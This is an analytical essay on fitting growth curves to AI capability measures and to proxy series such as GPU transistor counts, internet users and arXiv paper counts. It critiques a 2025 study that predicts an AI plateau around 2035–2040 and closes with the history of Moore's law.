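# Hardware and technology-adoption series as proxies for AI capability trends

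## How growth curves are fitted and tested

A growth curve is a formula that gives the size of a quantity at each date, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the number of people online. Forecasters choose the numbers in the formula that best fit past data, then extend the curve into the future. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) want to predict capability, meaning what AI systems can do, but the record of it is short. Researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems come close to full marks and their scores no longer separate good systems from better ones.

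Records of hardware and technology adoption go back much further than records of AI capability. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) checked a growth model of AI against transistor counts for graphics processors (GPUs) since 1982 and internet-user figures since 1992. A proxy series is one used in place of a quantity that is harder to measure. How much it supports an AI forecast depends on what the forecaster uses it for and how the curve was tested.

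### Two direct measures of capability

The proxies are compared with two measures of capability that cover a wider range than any single benchmark. One is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with 50% success. For each model, METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

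METR's time-horizon series has few data points, and the newest are the least reliable. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Its web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning from May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published further measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment.

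The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying method, which treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as a function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The method estimates capability and difficulty together, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI scales the index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and the index has no maximum.

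Neither the ECI nor METR's time horizon has a trend built into it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the ECI fit makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date or computing power, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that release dates enter METR's chart only when the points are plotted. The growth in either series is therefore a finding, but its shape depends on the unit. When the ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a model family that gained a steady 10 points a year would trace a straight line on the ECI and an exponential, with about two doublings a year, on the time horizon. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions fix the spacing of the ECI scale, much as they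 do for IQ. A transistor count does not depend on such assumptions. A forecaster who applies a curve from transistors to "AI capability" therefore has to name the measure of capability expected to follow it.

### Three uses of a borrowed series

The most modest use of a proxy is to test a type of curve. If S-shaped curves describe the spread of many technologies, that is some reason to expect one in AI. This assumes that whatever slows growth in those technologies also operates in AI, and that the forecaster did not pick the comparison series because their growth slows. Even if both assumptions hold, the comparison supports only the shape of the curve. The number of internet users cannot exceed the number of people, so that series has a ceiling known in advance. The time horizon and the ECI have no comparable ceiling, so forecasters need other evidence to estimate when AI would level off.

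A proxy can also stand for an input to AI capability. Transistor counts do not matter in themselves to people who use computers, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) notes, but they affect the speed and cost of computing, which affect what developers can train. To use such a proxy, a forecaster needs a measured relation between the input and capability, and must account for the other inputs. For example, if transistors per chip stopped rising, a developer could still buy more chips or find a method that needs fewer.

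*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) treats processor performance as the level of artificial intelligence itself, not just a proxy for it. It derives the date of a "singularity" from the growth rate of that level and the ratio between human intelligence and that level. The paper describes its computations as an illustration. The date could be more than that only if processor performance and capability kept a fixed relation over the whole range, including the part that nobody has observed. Better software would break that relation by raising capability on the same processor.

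### Exponential, logistic and multi-logistic curves

In exponential growth a quantity grows by the same factor in every equal period:

y(t) = y₀ · e^(rt)

Here y₀ is the starting value, r the growth rate and t the time elapsed. The doubling time is constant at ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r.

A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out almost exponentially, grows fastest at a midpoint and then levels off. In the notation of Jin and colleagues:

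L(t) = a₀ + A / (1 + e^(−(t − M)/W))

A is the ceiling, measured from the starting level a₀. M is the midpoint, the date when the curve has covered half the distance to the ceiling. W sets the speed, and a smaller W means a steeper rise.

With a₀ = 0, A = 100, M = 2020 and W = 2 years, the curve reaches 50 in 2020, when it is rising by A/(4W) = 12.5 a year. It takes about 4.4 W, or just under nine years, to climb from 10 to 90. Long before the midpoint, it grows by a factor of nearly e (2.72) every two years, a doubling time of about 1.4 years. The table compares it with a logistic curve that has the same W but a ceiling ten times as high, and with a pure exponential. All three start from almost the same value.

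| Year | Logistic, ceiling 100, midpoint 2020 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000, midpoint 2024.6 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2012 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 2014 | 4.74 | 4.95 | 4.98 |
| 2016 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 2018 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| 2020 | 50.0 | 90.9 | 100 |
| 2024 | 88.1 | 425 | 739 |
| 2030 | 99.3 | 937 | 14,841 |

Up to 2014 the three curves lie within 5% of one another, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After that, one levels off at 100, another levels off at 1,000 and the third keeps growing without limit. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons, because when the data cover only the early part of the S, small differences in them produce very different ceilings. Early data can establish a growth rate but not a ceiling, and the difficulty of estimating a ceiling is not evidence that growth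 will stay exponential.

A multi-logistic curve adds several logistic curves together, one for each wave of growth:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave has its own ceiling aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and speed wᵢ. If a second wave with a ceiling of 300, a midpoint in 2035 and the same speed is added to the first curve in the table, the sum stays near 100 in the later 2020s, reaches 250 in 2035 and flattens out again near 400. The formula is flexible, but each wave adds three parameters. It also does not specify when the next wave begins, so a forecaster who fits two waves to the past and extends the curve is assuming there will be no third.

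### R-squared and the Akaike criterion

The commonest score for a fit is R-squared (R²), also known as the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − RSS / TSS

RSS, the residual sum of squares, adds up the squared distances between the data and the curve. TSS, the total sum of squares, does the same for the distances between the data and their average. R² therefore compares the curve with a flat line at that average. A value of 1 means the curve fits perfectly, and 0 means it fits only as well as the flat line.

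R² compares a curve's errors with those of a flat line at the data's average. A flat line describes data that have risen steadily for years very badly, so almost any smooth rising curve gets a high R². For example, the best straight line through the first ten square numbers (1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100) has an R² of 0.95, although it starts at −11 and has the wrong shape. At the twentieth step it gives 198, while the true value is 400. The curves in the table score even higher. If the true curve is the one with a ceiling of 100 and a forecaster has its exact yearly values from 2010 to 2014, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 has an R² of 0.995 and the exponential has an R² of 0.994, even though neither was fitted to those values.

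Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, took 26 points on a known S-curve and added random noise at six strengths, generating 2,000 data sets for each strength. They then fitted nine different S-shaped formulas to every data set. Even at the highest noise, all nine formulas had an average adjusted R² (R² corrected for the number of parameters) above 0.99. With little noise, the formula with the highest adjusted R² was the true one in only 43% of the data sets.

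The Akaike information criterion (AIC) did much better. For a least-squares fit it is

AIC = N · ln(RSS / N) + 2k

where N is the number of data points and k the number of parameters. Lower is better, and only differences between curves fitted to the same data count. The term 2k is a penalty for flexibility. With 30 data points, an extra logistic wave with its three parameters has to cut RSS by about 18% before the AIC improves at all. A corrected version, AICc, raises the penalty when data are few. In the low-noise simulations AICc found the true formula in 82% of the data sets. One rival formula was worse by 78 points, which Spiess and Neumeyer convert into a difference in weight of evidence of 16 orders of magnitude. In R² the same two formulas differed only from the fourth decimal place on.

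That result slightly overstates how well the AIC works, because the true formula was always among the nine candidates. The AIC only ranks the candidate curves, so it can't show whether all of them are wrong. At the highest noise level, which was only 4% of the range of the data, AICc found the true formula in 49% of cases. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent from one point to the next. Cumulative counts violate this assumption badly, because each yearly total includes the totals before it. Thirty such points therefore hold less information than thirty separate measurements, and the AIC makes the winning curve look more certain than it is.

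### Tests on data the curve has not met

R² and the AIC, as forecasters usually compute them, both describe in-sample fit, which is how closely a curve matches the data used to set its parameters. An out-of-sample test compares the curve's predictions with data not used in the fit. For a growth forecast, the informative out-of-sample test is the hindcast, in which the forecaster fits the curve to data up to some past date and then checks it against later data. In the example, a forecaster whose data ended in 2014 could not have chosen between the three curves on in-sample fit. Ten more years of data would have distinguished them, since their predictions for 2024 were 88, 425 and 739.

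Statistical cross-validation is a different procedure, in which the analyst divides the data into several parts, often five, fits the model to all but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been left out once. Nguyen and Fithian used five-fold cross-validation on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models to compare ways of estimating the time horizon. One alternative, which gives all the AI models the same slope, beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 scores. The procedure suits their question of how well a fitted curve predicts success on tasks it was not fitted to. It does not test whether time horizons will keep doubling, and they do not dispute the observed exponential growth.

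Cross-validation with randomly chosen years is a weak test of a growth curve, because the year left out usually has neighbours on both sides and any smooth curve can interpolate between them. When 2012 is left out of the example, the curves predict 1.80, 1.83 and 1.83. Jin and colleagues use "cross-validation" to mean fitting curves to further data sets, which does not involve holding out data in this sense.

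A random split can also mislead in small samples. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating their capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models in METR's data. They validated it on the rest and reported an R² of 0.85. FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, had an R² of 0.97 on its own, but it shared only around ten models with METR's data, and Ho and colleagues warn that very high correlations are easy to get with so few points. The median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Some benchmarks, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, had values below zero, meaning that a flat line would have predicted the time horizon better. The fit supports converting between two measures of capability, but it is not evidence about the future of either, because the split was random and not by date.

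*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, includes a proper hindcast. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of METR's time horizons for leading models released before what it calls the coding-agent break, then compares the line with the results of later models. The paper notes that this check shows how well the earlier trend tracked later results but cannot validate its future path. A forecast from a single cut-off date can also do well by chance. Moving the cut-off forward year by year and scoring each forecast the same length of time ahead gives a fairer picture, but this requires a long series, which AI capability lacks.

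### Raw values and logarithms

The forecaster first has to decide what the fit should minimise. The usual method, least squares, picks the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between the curve and the data. When it is applied to raw values, the largest values have most of the influence on the fit, and in a growing series those are the newest.

If yearly data double every two years, each value is about 1.41 times the one before, and the squares double every year. In a long series, the last year then holds about half of the sum of squares, and the last three years hold about seven eighths. In a forty-year record, the first thirty years hold less than a thousandth. If the typical error is a fixed percentage of the value, the squared errors follow the same pattern. A 10% error in the final year then adds about ten thousand times as much to the sum of squared errors as a 100%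 error twenty years earlier. A least-squares fit to all four decades is therefore in practice a fit to the last few years, because the earlier values are so close to zero that almost any curve leaves only small errors there.

For AI the effect is worse, because the newest points are also the least certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists rounded time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 alone accounts for about three quarters of the sum of the squares of these five values, and METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. The ceiling and midpoint of an S-curve fitted to the raw values would therefore depend largely on where in that interval the true value lies.

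Taking logarithms before fitting turns an exponential into a straight line, which is why Our World in Data treats a straight line on a logarithmic axis as a sign of a constant growth rate, both in Gordon Moore's 1965 chart of components per chip and in modern charts. Taking logarithms also changes the weights, so that equal percentage errors count equally whether they fall in the first decade or the last. This is the natural choice when errors are proportional to size, as they roughly are for quantities that grow a thousandfold. The drawback is that the smallest and oldest values, which are often the worst documented, affect the fit as much as the rest.

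Logarithms also make a bend harder to see. At its midpoint in 2020, the first curve in the table is at 50, while the exponential is at 100. That gap is as large as the curve's own value on the raw scale, but on a logarithmic scale it is only one doubling, after a rise of more than six doublings since 2010. Scatter of one doubling in either direction would hide it. A forecaster looking for early signs of a ceiling therefore has some reason to use raw values, provided that the latest points are well measured. Fits to the raw and logarithmic values can then disagree, and their AIC values can't be compared without a correction, because taking logarithms changes the quantity whose errors the formula adds up.

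## A growth model of AI checked against GPU transistors and internet users

Jin and colleagues, who work at two defence and nuclear research institutes and a university in China, posted their study in February 2025 with a header naming the journal *Physica A*. In a blog post written with AI assistance, Shimabukuro (2025) dates the journal version to 15 April 2025 and takes the model to support a technological singularity before 2040. Jin and colleagues instead conclude that a singularity, which they define as the point at which AI surpasses people in all areas and its progress becomes explosive, is unlikely in the foreseeable future. No one seems to have published a reply to the study.

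### Three waves of notable systems

The main data set is a running total of well-known AI systems, published by Our World in Data, with 60 yearly values between 1950 and 2023. It gives totals for all systems and for those from academia, industry and collaborations between the two. Jin and colleagues model growth as the sum of three logistic curves because AI history is commonly described as "three peaks and two troughs". They use two curves each for industry and the collaborations because the first wave was almost entirely academic. The study does not test whether a different number of curves would fit better.

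They fitted the curves by least squares to the raw counts, so the most recent years dominate the result. For all systems together the fit gave these values:

| Wave | Ceiling (systems) | Midpoint | Speed W (years) | Span of the wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.20 | 1957.25 | 2.25 | 1950–1965 |
| Second | 63.44 | 1993.25 | 7.32 | 1967–2020 |
| Third | 1,664.85 | 2024.46 | 4.33 | 2009–2040 |

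The span of each wave runs from two σ before the midpoint to two σ after it, where

σ = πW / √3

σ is the standard deviation of the bell-shaped curve that yearly additions follow. Two σ after its midpoint, a logistic curve has risen about 97% of the way to its ceiling. The forecast's 2040 date is therefore a conventional cut-off on a smooth curve, and the model doesn't predict any particular event that year. The fit to research papers, described below, reaches the same cut-off in 2036. Together, the two dates give the forecast that the current wave will fade "around 2035-2040".

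A running total cannot fall, so the decline is in the number of new systems each year. The published parameters imply about 96 new systems a year around the midpoint, 31 in 2035 and 11 in 2040. The total would reach about 1,700 in 2040, a little more than twice its 2023 level.

Jin and colleagues make their forecast conditional on no fundamental innovation appearing, but they expect one before the third wave runs out, as happened with the first two. The size of a fourth wave is hard to predict from earlier ones, since the second ceiling was about four times the first and the third is 26 times the second. A forecaster who had fitted the first two waves and assumed no third would have put the limit at about 79 systems, but by 2023 the fitted total was 771. So even if the third wave levels off on schedule, the conclusion about the singularity needs a separate argument that no new wave is coming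 soon. Jin and colleagues argue that large language models (LLMs) extend existing deep learning and involve no theoretical breakthrough, but this is a judgement about the technology that the curve fitting provides no evidence for.

### How the rival curves scored

Jin and colleagues compared their model with four other curves. The scores below are for all systems together. Reduced chi-square is the squared error per data point, adjusted for the number of free parameters. Lower scores are better on every measure except R².

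| Curve | Reduced chi-square | AIC | Mean percentage error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-wave logistic | 14.46 | 168.55 | 3.4% | 0.9996 |
| Log-periodic power law | 15.45 | 168.88 | 15.4% | 0.9995 |
| Single logistic | 462.21 | 371.08 | 49.8% | 0.9847 |
| Exponential | 1,600.71 | 443.68 | 34.7% | 0.9452 |
| Polynomial | 2,322.37 | 467.94 | 122% | 0.9231 |

The three-wave curve fits best on every measure. Jin and colleagues also stress that the exponential fit worse than the single logistic, which they say "strongly refutes" the view that AI will keep growing exponentially. The exponential did have larger squared errors, which mostly reflect the last few years, but it was closer to the data than the single logistic in percentage terms.

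The exponential was also at a disadvantage because it had only one free parameter. An exponential normally has two, a starting level and a growth rate, so Jin and colleagues seem to have held one of them fixed. The number of free parameters can be worked out from the printed reduced chi-square and AIC, because both depend on that number and the squared error, and there were 60 data points. In all three categories, the exponential's two scores agree only if it had one free parameter.

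The ranking of the exponential and the single logistic may depend on how the exponential was set up. In a rough calculation that uses the three-wave curve in place of the yearly data, an exponential that grows by about 14% a year and reaches 771 systems in 2023 has less than half the squared error of the published exponential. Its error is about the same as the single logistic's.

The three-wave curve would still fit far better than either, but most of its advantage comes from following the slow decades before 2010, and a forecast depends only on the shape of the third wave. A fair comparison would use a model that keeps the first two waves and lets the third grow exponentially, which the study does not include. Growth in the counts may well be slowing, since the fitted third wave grows by about 26% a year at first and by about 15% in 2023. But percentage growth also slows in a series that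 gains a steady 90 systems a year, and such a series has no ceiling.

### The log-periodic power law

The log-periodic power law came within 0.33 AIC points of the three-wave model, which by the usual conversion makes the three-wave model only about 1.2 times as well supported. The printed scores for the log-periodic curve contain at least one error, because its R² for the collaborations equals that of the three-wave model while its reduced chi-square is nine times as high, which is impossible. If the log-periodic curve had its customary seven parameters, the AIC gap for all systems would be a little over 2 points, which is still modest. The three-wave model is clearly better only in percentage error, because it fits the small early counts more closely.

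The formula describes growth that speeds up towards a critical date t_c:

y(t) = A + (t_c − t)^β · [B + C · cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)]

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, explain where the power of (t_c − t) comes from. In a logistic model of population, a fixed limit on the number of people that the land can support slows growth down. If technology keeps raising that limit well ahead of the population, the braking term drops out and the equation becomes

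dp/dt = r · p^(1+δ)

with δ above zero. The growth rate now rises with the population p itself, and the solution is proportional to (t_c − t)^(−1/δ). When δ = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. World population did speed up in this way for a while: it took 123 years to go from one billion to two, and 47 years to go from two billion to four.

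The cosine adds waves that get shorter as the critical date approaches. Jin and colleagues cite *Log-periodic self-similarity* (2003) for this curve. In that paper, Drożdż, Grümmer and colleagues applied it to stock markets and assumed that each wave lasts about half as long as the one before.

If β is negative, the quantity becomes infinite at the critical date, and if β lies between 0 and 1, it stays finite but its growth rate becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette take neither result literally and interpret the date as the sign of an abrupt change of regime. In either case growth speeds up until that date, while a logistic wave slows down after its midpoint. The two curves score nearly the same on past data but give opposite forecasts, and the study discusses only the one with a ceiling. It does not publish the critical date or any other parameter of the power law, so readers cannot check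 what that curve predicts for AI.

Curves of this family have a poor record as forecasts, so none of this is evidence that a singularity is near. Johansen and Sornette estimated a critical date of 2052 ± 10 for population and the economy, but a fit to the population data without the waves gave 2078. They also found that many fits of the simple power law were almost equally good. World population growth had already peaked in 1970. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population data and found a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) opens with this episode. Drożdż and colleagues expected the largest stock-market decline on record around 2025, but that year passed without one.

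The near-tie does show a gap in the argument against the singularity. Jin and colleagues treat exponential growth as the mathematical form of the singularity hypothesis, so they count a better fit from logistic curves as evidence against it. But exponential growth stays finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models growth as dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 gives exponential growth and any higher r gives a singularity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Jin and colleagues cite for the exponential view, expected growth faster than exponential but thought a literal mathematical singularity unlikely. The light-hearted blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* explicitly chooses a hyperbola to fit AI series because an exponential would never produce a singularity date.

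### A ceiling inferred from the lower half of a curve

The midpoint of the third wave, 2024.46, comes after the last data point, 2023, when the fitted wave had reached 42% of its ceiling. The data therefore contain no year in which additions were falling, and the estimated ceiling depends entirely on how sharply the wave's growth rate had begun to fall.

Jin and colleagues fitted academia, industry and collaborations separately, which makes it possible to test how firmly the data determine the ceiling. The table shows rounded figures calculated from the published parameters.

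| Series | Third-wave midpoint | Fitted count in 2023 | Forecast for 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 2017.63 | 261 | 341 |
| Industry | 2022.76 | 331 | 618 |
| Collaborations | 2021.73 | 175 | 288 |
| Sum of the three | | 768 | 1,247 |
| All systems, fitted directly | 2024.46 | 771 | 1,699 |

Fitting the total directly and adding up the separate fits for the three categories give 2023 totals within three systems of each other, but the 2040 totals differ by about 450. Over that period, the total slightly more than doubles in the direct fit and grows by about 60% in the separate fits. All three categories pass their midpoints before 2023 in the separate fits, while the total passes its midpoint after 2023 in the direct fit. All of these curves fit their data with an R² above 0.998.

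The forecast chart nevertheless has narrow error bands. The printed formula for the standard deviation of a prediction is

S = √( σ² · [1/n + (x_t − x̄)² / Σxᵢ²] )

where σ² is now the error variance of the fit, n is the number of data points, x_t is the year of the forecast and x̄ is the average year in the data. This closely resembles the textbook formula for a straight line. In the textbook version, the sum in the denominator is over squared distances from the average year, so that the band widens as the forecast moves away from the data. The printed version sums the squares of the years themselves. If the years go in as calendar numbers, each square is about four million, and the second term almost vanishes. The band in 2040 is then less than 0.1% wider than in the middle of the data. With the reported error score it comes to about one system either way, on a forecast of 1,700.

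With the textbook denominator, the band would be nearly three times as wide in 2040 as in the middle of the data, but still far too narrow. The formula is meant for straight lines, so it leaves out the main uncertainty in an S-curve, which is the height of the ceiling. The gap of 450 systems between the two estimates of the total is a better guide to that uncertainty, but it probably understates it, because both estimates are based on the assumption that a ceiling exists.

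### What a count of systems measures

Even a correct forecast of the count would only predict how many notable systems developers produce. GPT-2 and GPT-4 each add one, despite their difference in capability. The number of new systems a year could fall because only a few companies can afford to train the best ones, or rise because many groups build similar systems, and neither change would be much evidence of what the best system can do. The count also depends on someone's judgement of which systems matter, often made years later.

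Capability has not followed the curve fitted to the number of systems. If it had, yearly gains would have been largest around 2024 and 2025 and would now be about to shrink. On METR's time-horizon measure, absolute gains were still growing with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although the estimate for that model is very uncertain. This contradicts the use of the number of systems to represent capability, but not the forecast of that number.

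*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Jin and colleagues, largely because it uses a different series. It extrapolates the exponential trend in METR's time horizons and projects AI roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. This projection has its own weakness, because it treats a ratio of task lengths as a ratio of capabilities. Still, much of the disagreement between the two papers is about what to measure, and comparing growth curves cannot resolve that.

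Counts of research papers are an even weaker proxy for AI capability. They rise when more people enter a field, when posting papers online becomes customary, and when AI tools make papers quicker to write. Archive rules also affect the counts. The archive arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, now accepts computer science reviews and position papers only after a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, which lowers the count.

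### Papers, transistors and internet users as checks

After fitting the systems, Jin and colleagues used three more data sets in what they call cross-validation experiments. The first is the running total of AI-related papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023, overall and in eight fields. They fitted a single logistic curve, reasoning that these years fall mainly within the third wave. The fit to the overall total has a ceiling of 388,933 papers, a speed of 3.09 years and a midpoint of 2024.88, close to the 2024.46 found for systems.

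This check is the most informative because the series has published parameters and measures something in AI itself. But the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The two series are not independent, since the same research community produces the systems and the papers. Both also end in 2023 while still rising strongly. When growth has only begun to slow, a logistic fit often places the midpoint near the end of the data, so two series that end in the same year can easily give similar midpoints.

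The individual fields agree much less, with midpoints ranging from 2018.92 for data structures and algorithms to 2026.96 for human-computer interaction. The eight fields' ceilings add up to about 274,000 papers, compared with a ceiling of 389,000 for the total, although the corresponding figures for 2023 differ by only about 10%. For computation and language, which includes much LLM research, the curve shows new papers per year falling by about a quarter between 2023 and 2025.

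The GPU series gives the average number of transistors in the GPUs introduced each year, with 34 yearly values between 1982 and 2022. It comes from a copy of Wikipedia's table of transistor counts. The average depends on the mix of products as well as the technology, because releasing many cheap cards in a year lowers it. The internet series has 28 yearly values between 1992 and 2020. Jin and colleagues describe it as the number of internet users, but the World Bank indicator they link to is the share of the population that uses the internet. If they fitted that indicator, we can learn very little from the levelling-off, since a share cannot pass 100%.

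Jin and colleagues fit a single logistic curve to each of these two series and show both in one figure. They write that the curves fit "perfectly", but they report no parameters, fit scores or rival curves for either series, so a reader can't tell whether an exponential would have fit the transistor counts just as well.

The study fitted a separate curve to all the data in each series, leaving no data against which to test predictions. Cross-validation in the statistical sense would mean setting some data aside and predicting them. For transistors, a forecaster could fit a logistic and an exponential curve to the data up to 2012 and compare both with the next ten years. The AI model could have been fitted to data up to 2015 and tested on the systems of 2016 to 2023.

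The exercise also does not test the central hypothesis that AI grows in several waves, because a single logistic has only one. A poor fit to the transistor data would not have counted against the three-wave model of AI systems.

Jin and colleagues also treat the two series as limits on AI. They reason that transistors provide the computing power to train models and that internet users produce the data. Because both fitted curves approach saturation after 2035, they conclude that shortages of computing power and data will become increasingly apparent. This use of the series is more sensible than testing the AI model against them, since both have some causal connection to AI, but the connection is loose. Internet users would keep writing after their number levelled off, so the stock of text would still grow, and developers could still buy more chips. Jin and colleagues give no relation between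 either input and the rate of AI progress, so they cannot show whether or when a plateau in the inputs would produce one in AI.

### The forecasts against later counts

The arXiv fit's forecast is precise enough to check. It puts the peak in new papers per year around 2025, at A/(4W), or about 31,500. The curve implies about 31,300 papers for calendar year 2025 and slightly fewer for 2026.

arXiv received 136,823 new computer science articles in 2025, plus 15,395 cross-listed from other subjects, according to its *Article statistics for 2025*. Jin and colleagues counted a narrower set, AI-related papers. Their forecast can be right only if such papers made up no more than about 23% of the new computer science articles.

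Computer vision alone reaches that share, with 2,905 entries in *Authors and titles for August 2025* (2025), about 24% of all computer science entries for the month. At that pace the field would produce about 35,000 entries a year, more than the curve implies for all AI-related papers. For vision, the curve implies about 6,800 papers in 2025 and only about 24,500 in all the years after 2024, a total that vision would pass in less than nine months at the August pace. The comparison is not exact, because the listing may include papers whose main field is not vision, and Jin and colleagues do not say how they counted such papers. But even if half the entries were such papers, the rest would still appear at about two and a half times the pace the curve implies for 2025.

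Growth rates provide a second check that depends less on how papers are counted. In the fitted curve, yearly additions rise by 32% between 2022 and 2025. *Article statistics for 2022* shows 4,635 new computer science articles in January 2022, and the number rose 82% to 8,432 in January 2025. If the January figures are typical, the forecast could hold only if AI's share of computer science papers fell by more than a quarter over those three years, which is hard to believe for that period. There was also no sign of a peak at the start of 2026. *Authors and titles for January 2026* had 10,471 entries by the 28th of the month, compared with 9,602 articles and cross-lists in all of January 2025.

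The forecast of AI papers was therefore almost certainly too low by 2025, two years after the data ended. AI tools may have helped to write some of the excess papers, and the excess is not evidence that capability grew faster than expected. But the excess does weaken the case for a plateau, because the arXiv series was the only one of the three checks with published parameters, and its ceiling now looks much too low.

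For AI systems, the direct fit implies totals of about 866 at the end of 2024, 962 at the end of 2025 and 1,057 at the end of 2026. The separate fits for the three categories add up to about 851 and 927 for the first two of those dates. A change in the selection criteria could hide a difference of 35 systems after two years. A fair test would need a count made by the same rules as the original, after compilers had had time to recognise the notable systems of those years. Even then, additions that stay near 96 a year until 2026 would be consistent with both the model and steady growth. The two begin to diverge clearly only around 2030, when additions in the model fall to about 69 a year.

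The GPU curve is the hardest to check because its only published prediction is near-saturation after 2035. Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs for AI, lists 80 billion transistors for its 2022 H100 and 208 billion for the Blackwell GPU it announced in 2024. This 160% rise in two years shows no sign of saturation, but it could still fit a logistic curve with a late midpoint, and figures for top products are not comparable with an average over all new GPUs. The growth rate also depends on what counts as one chip, because the Blackwell GPU joins two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each. Counted per piece, the increase over the H100 is 30%.

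## Transistor density and the form of Moore's law

The growth rate in Moore's law, like that of Nvidia's GPUs, depends on the quantity measured. In its usual form, the law holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it is the best-known example of a technology growing exponentially for half a century. But people have stated the law for several quantities, and S-curves fit the record of at least one of them better than an exponential does.

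### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. Larger circuits also fail more often, so beyond some point the cost per component rises again. Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975, roughly doubling every year. According to the Computer History Museum, he based this projection on five data points from 1959 to 1964.

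The forecast held up well for its ten years. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had roughly doubled every year. Yearly doubling from 1959 to 1975 multiplies the number of components per chip by about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, and finer lines set closer together for a factor of 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in the design of circuits and devices, such as giving less of the surface to insulation and wiring. He saw no reason for the first two factors to slow down, but he thought design could contribute only another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s. His figures are consistent with this, since larger chips and finer lines alone had multiplied the count 640-fold in 16 years, a doubling every 21 months.

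Moore predicted the slowdown while the curve still looked exponential. He split the growth into three causes and saw that one of them was about to run out. Mollick (2006) uses much the same causes and finds that they explain most of the growth in transistors per chip.

The popular version, with a doubling every 18 months, comes from another Intel executive, David House. According to the Wikipedia article *Moore's law*, he noted in 1975 that doubling the transistor count every two years would double chip performance about every 18 months. Versions of the law also differ in what they count. Moore originally used the number of components at which the cost per component was lowest, a condition that later versions drop. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) states the law for transistors per square inch, while Our World in Data plots transistors per chip and calls that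 density.

Muir and colleagues also point out that chipmakers used the law to plan their research. Some of the regularity may therefore come from the industry keeping to a published timetable, and a field without one may not grow as evenly.

### Why count and density grow at different rates

The number of transistors on a chip is density times area, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) separated the two for Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013, using the densest product of each year. Transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in the early years and every 25 months later, close to Moore's two figures. Chip area doubled every 8.3 years, so density grew more slowly than the count, doubling every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months from 1973.

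These figures are consistent with one another. Subtracting the growth in area from the growth in count gives doubling times for density of about 16 and 33 months, almost exactly what Burg and Ausubel found. Moore's 1975 factors are also consistent with them. Finer lines and better design had multiplied density about 3,200-fold in 16 years, a doubling every 16 or 17 months.

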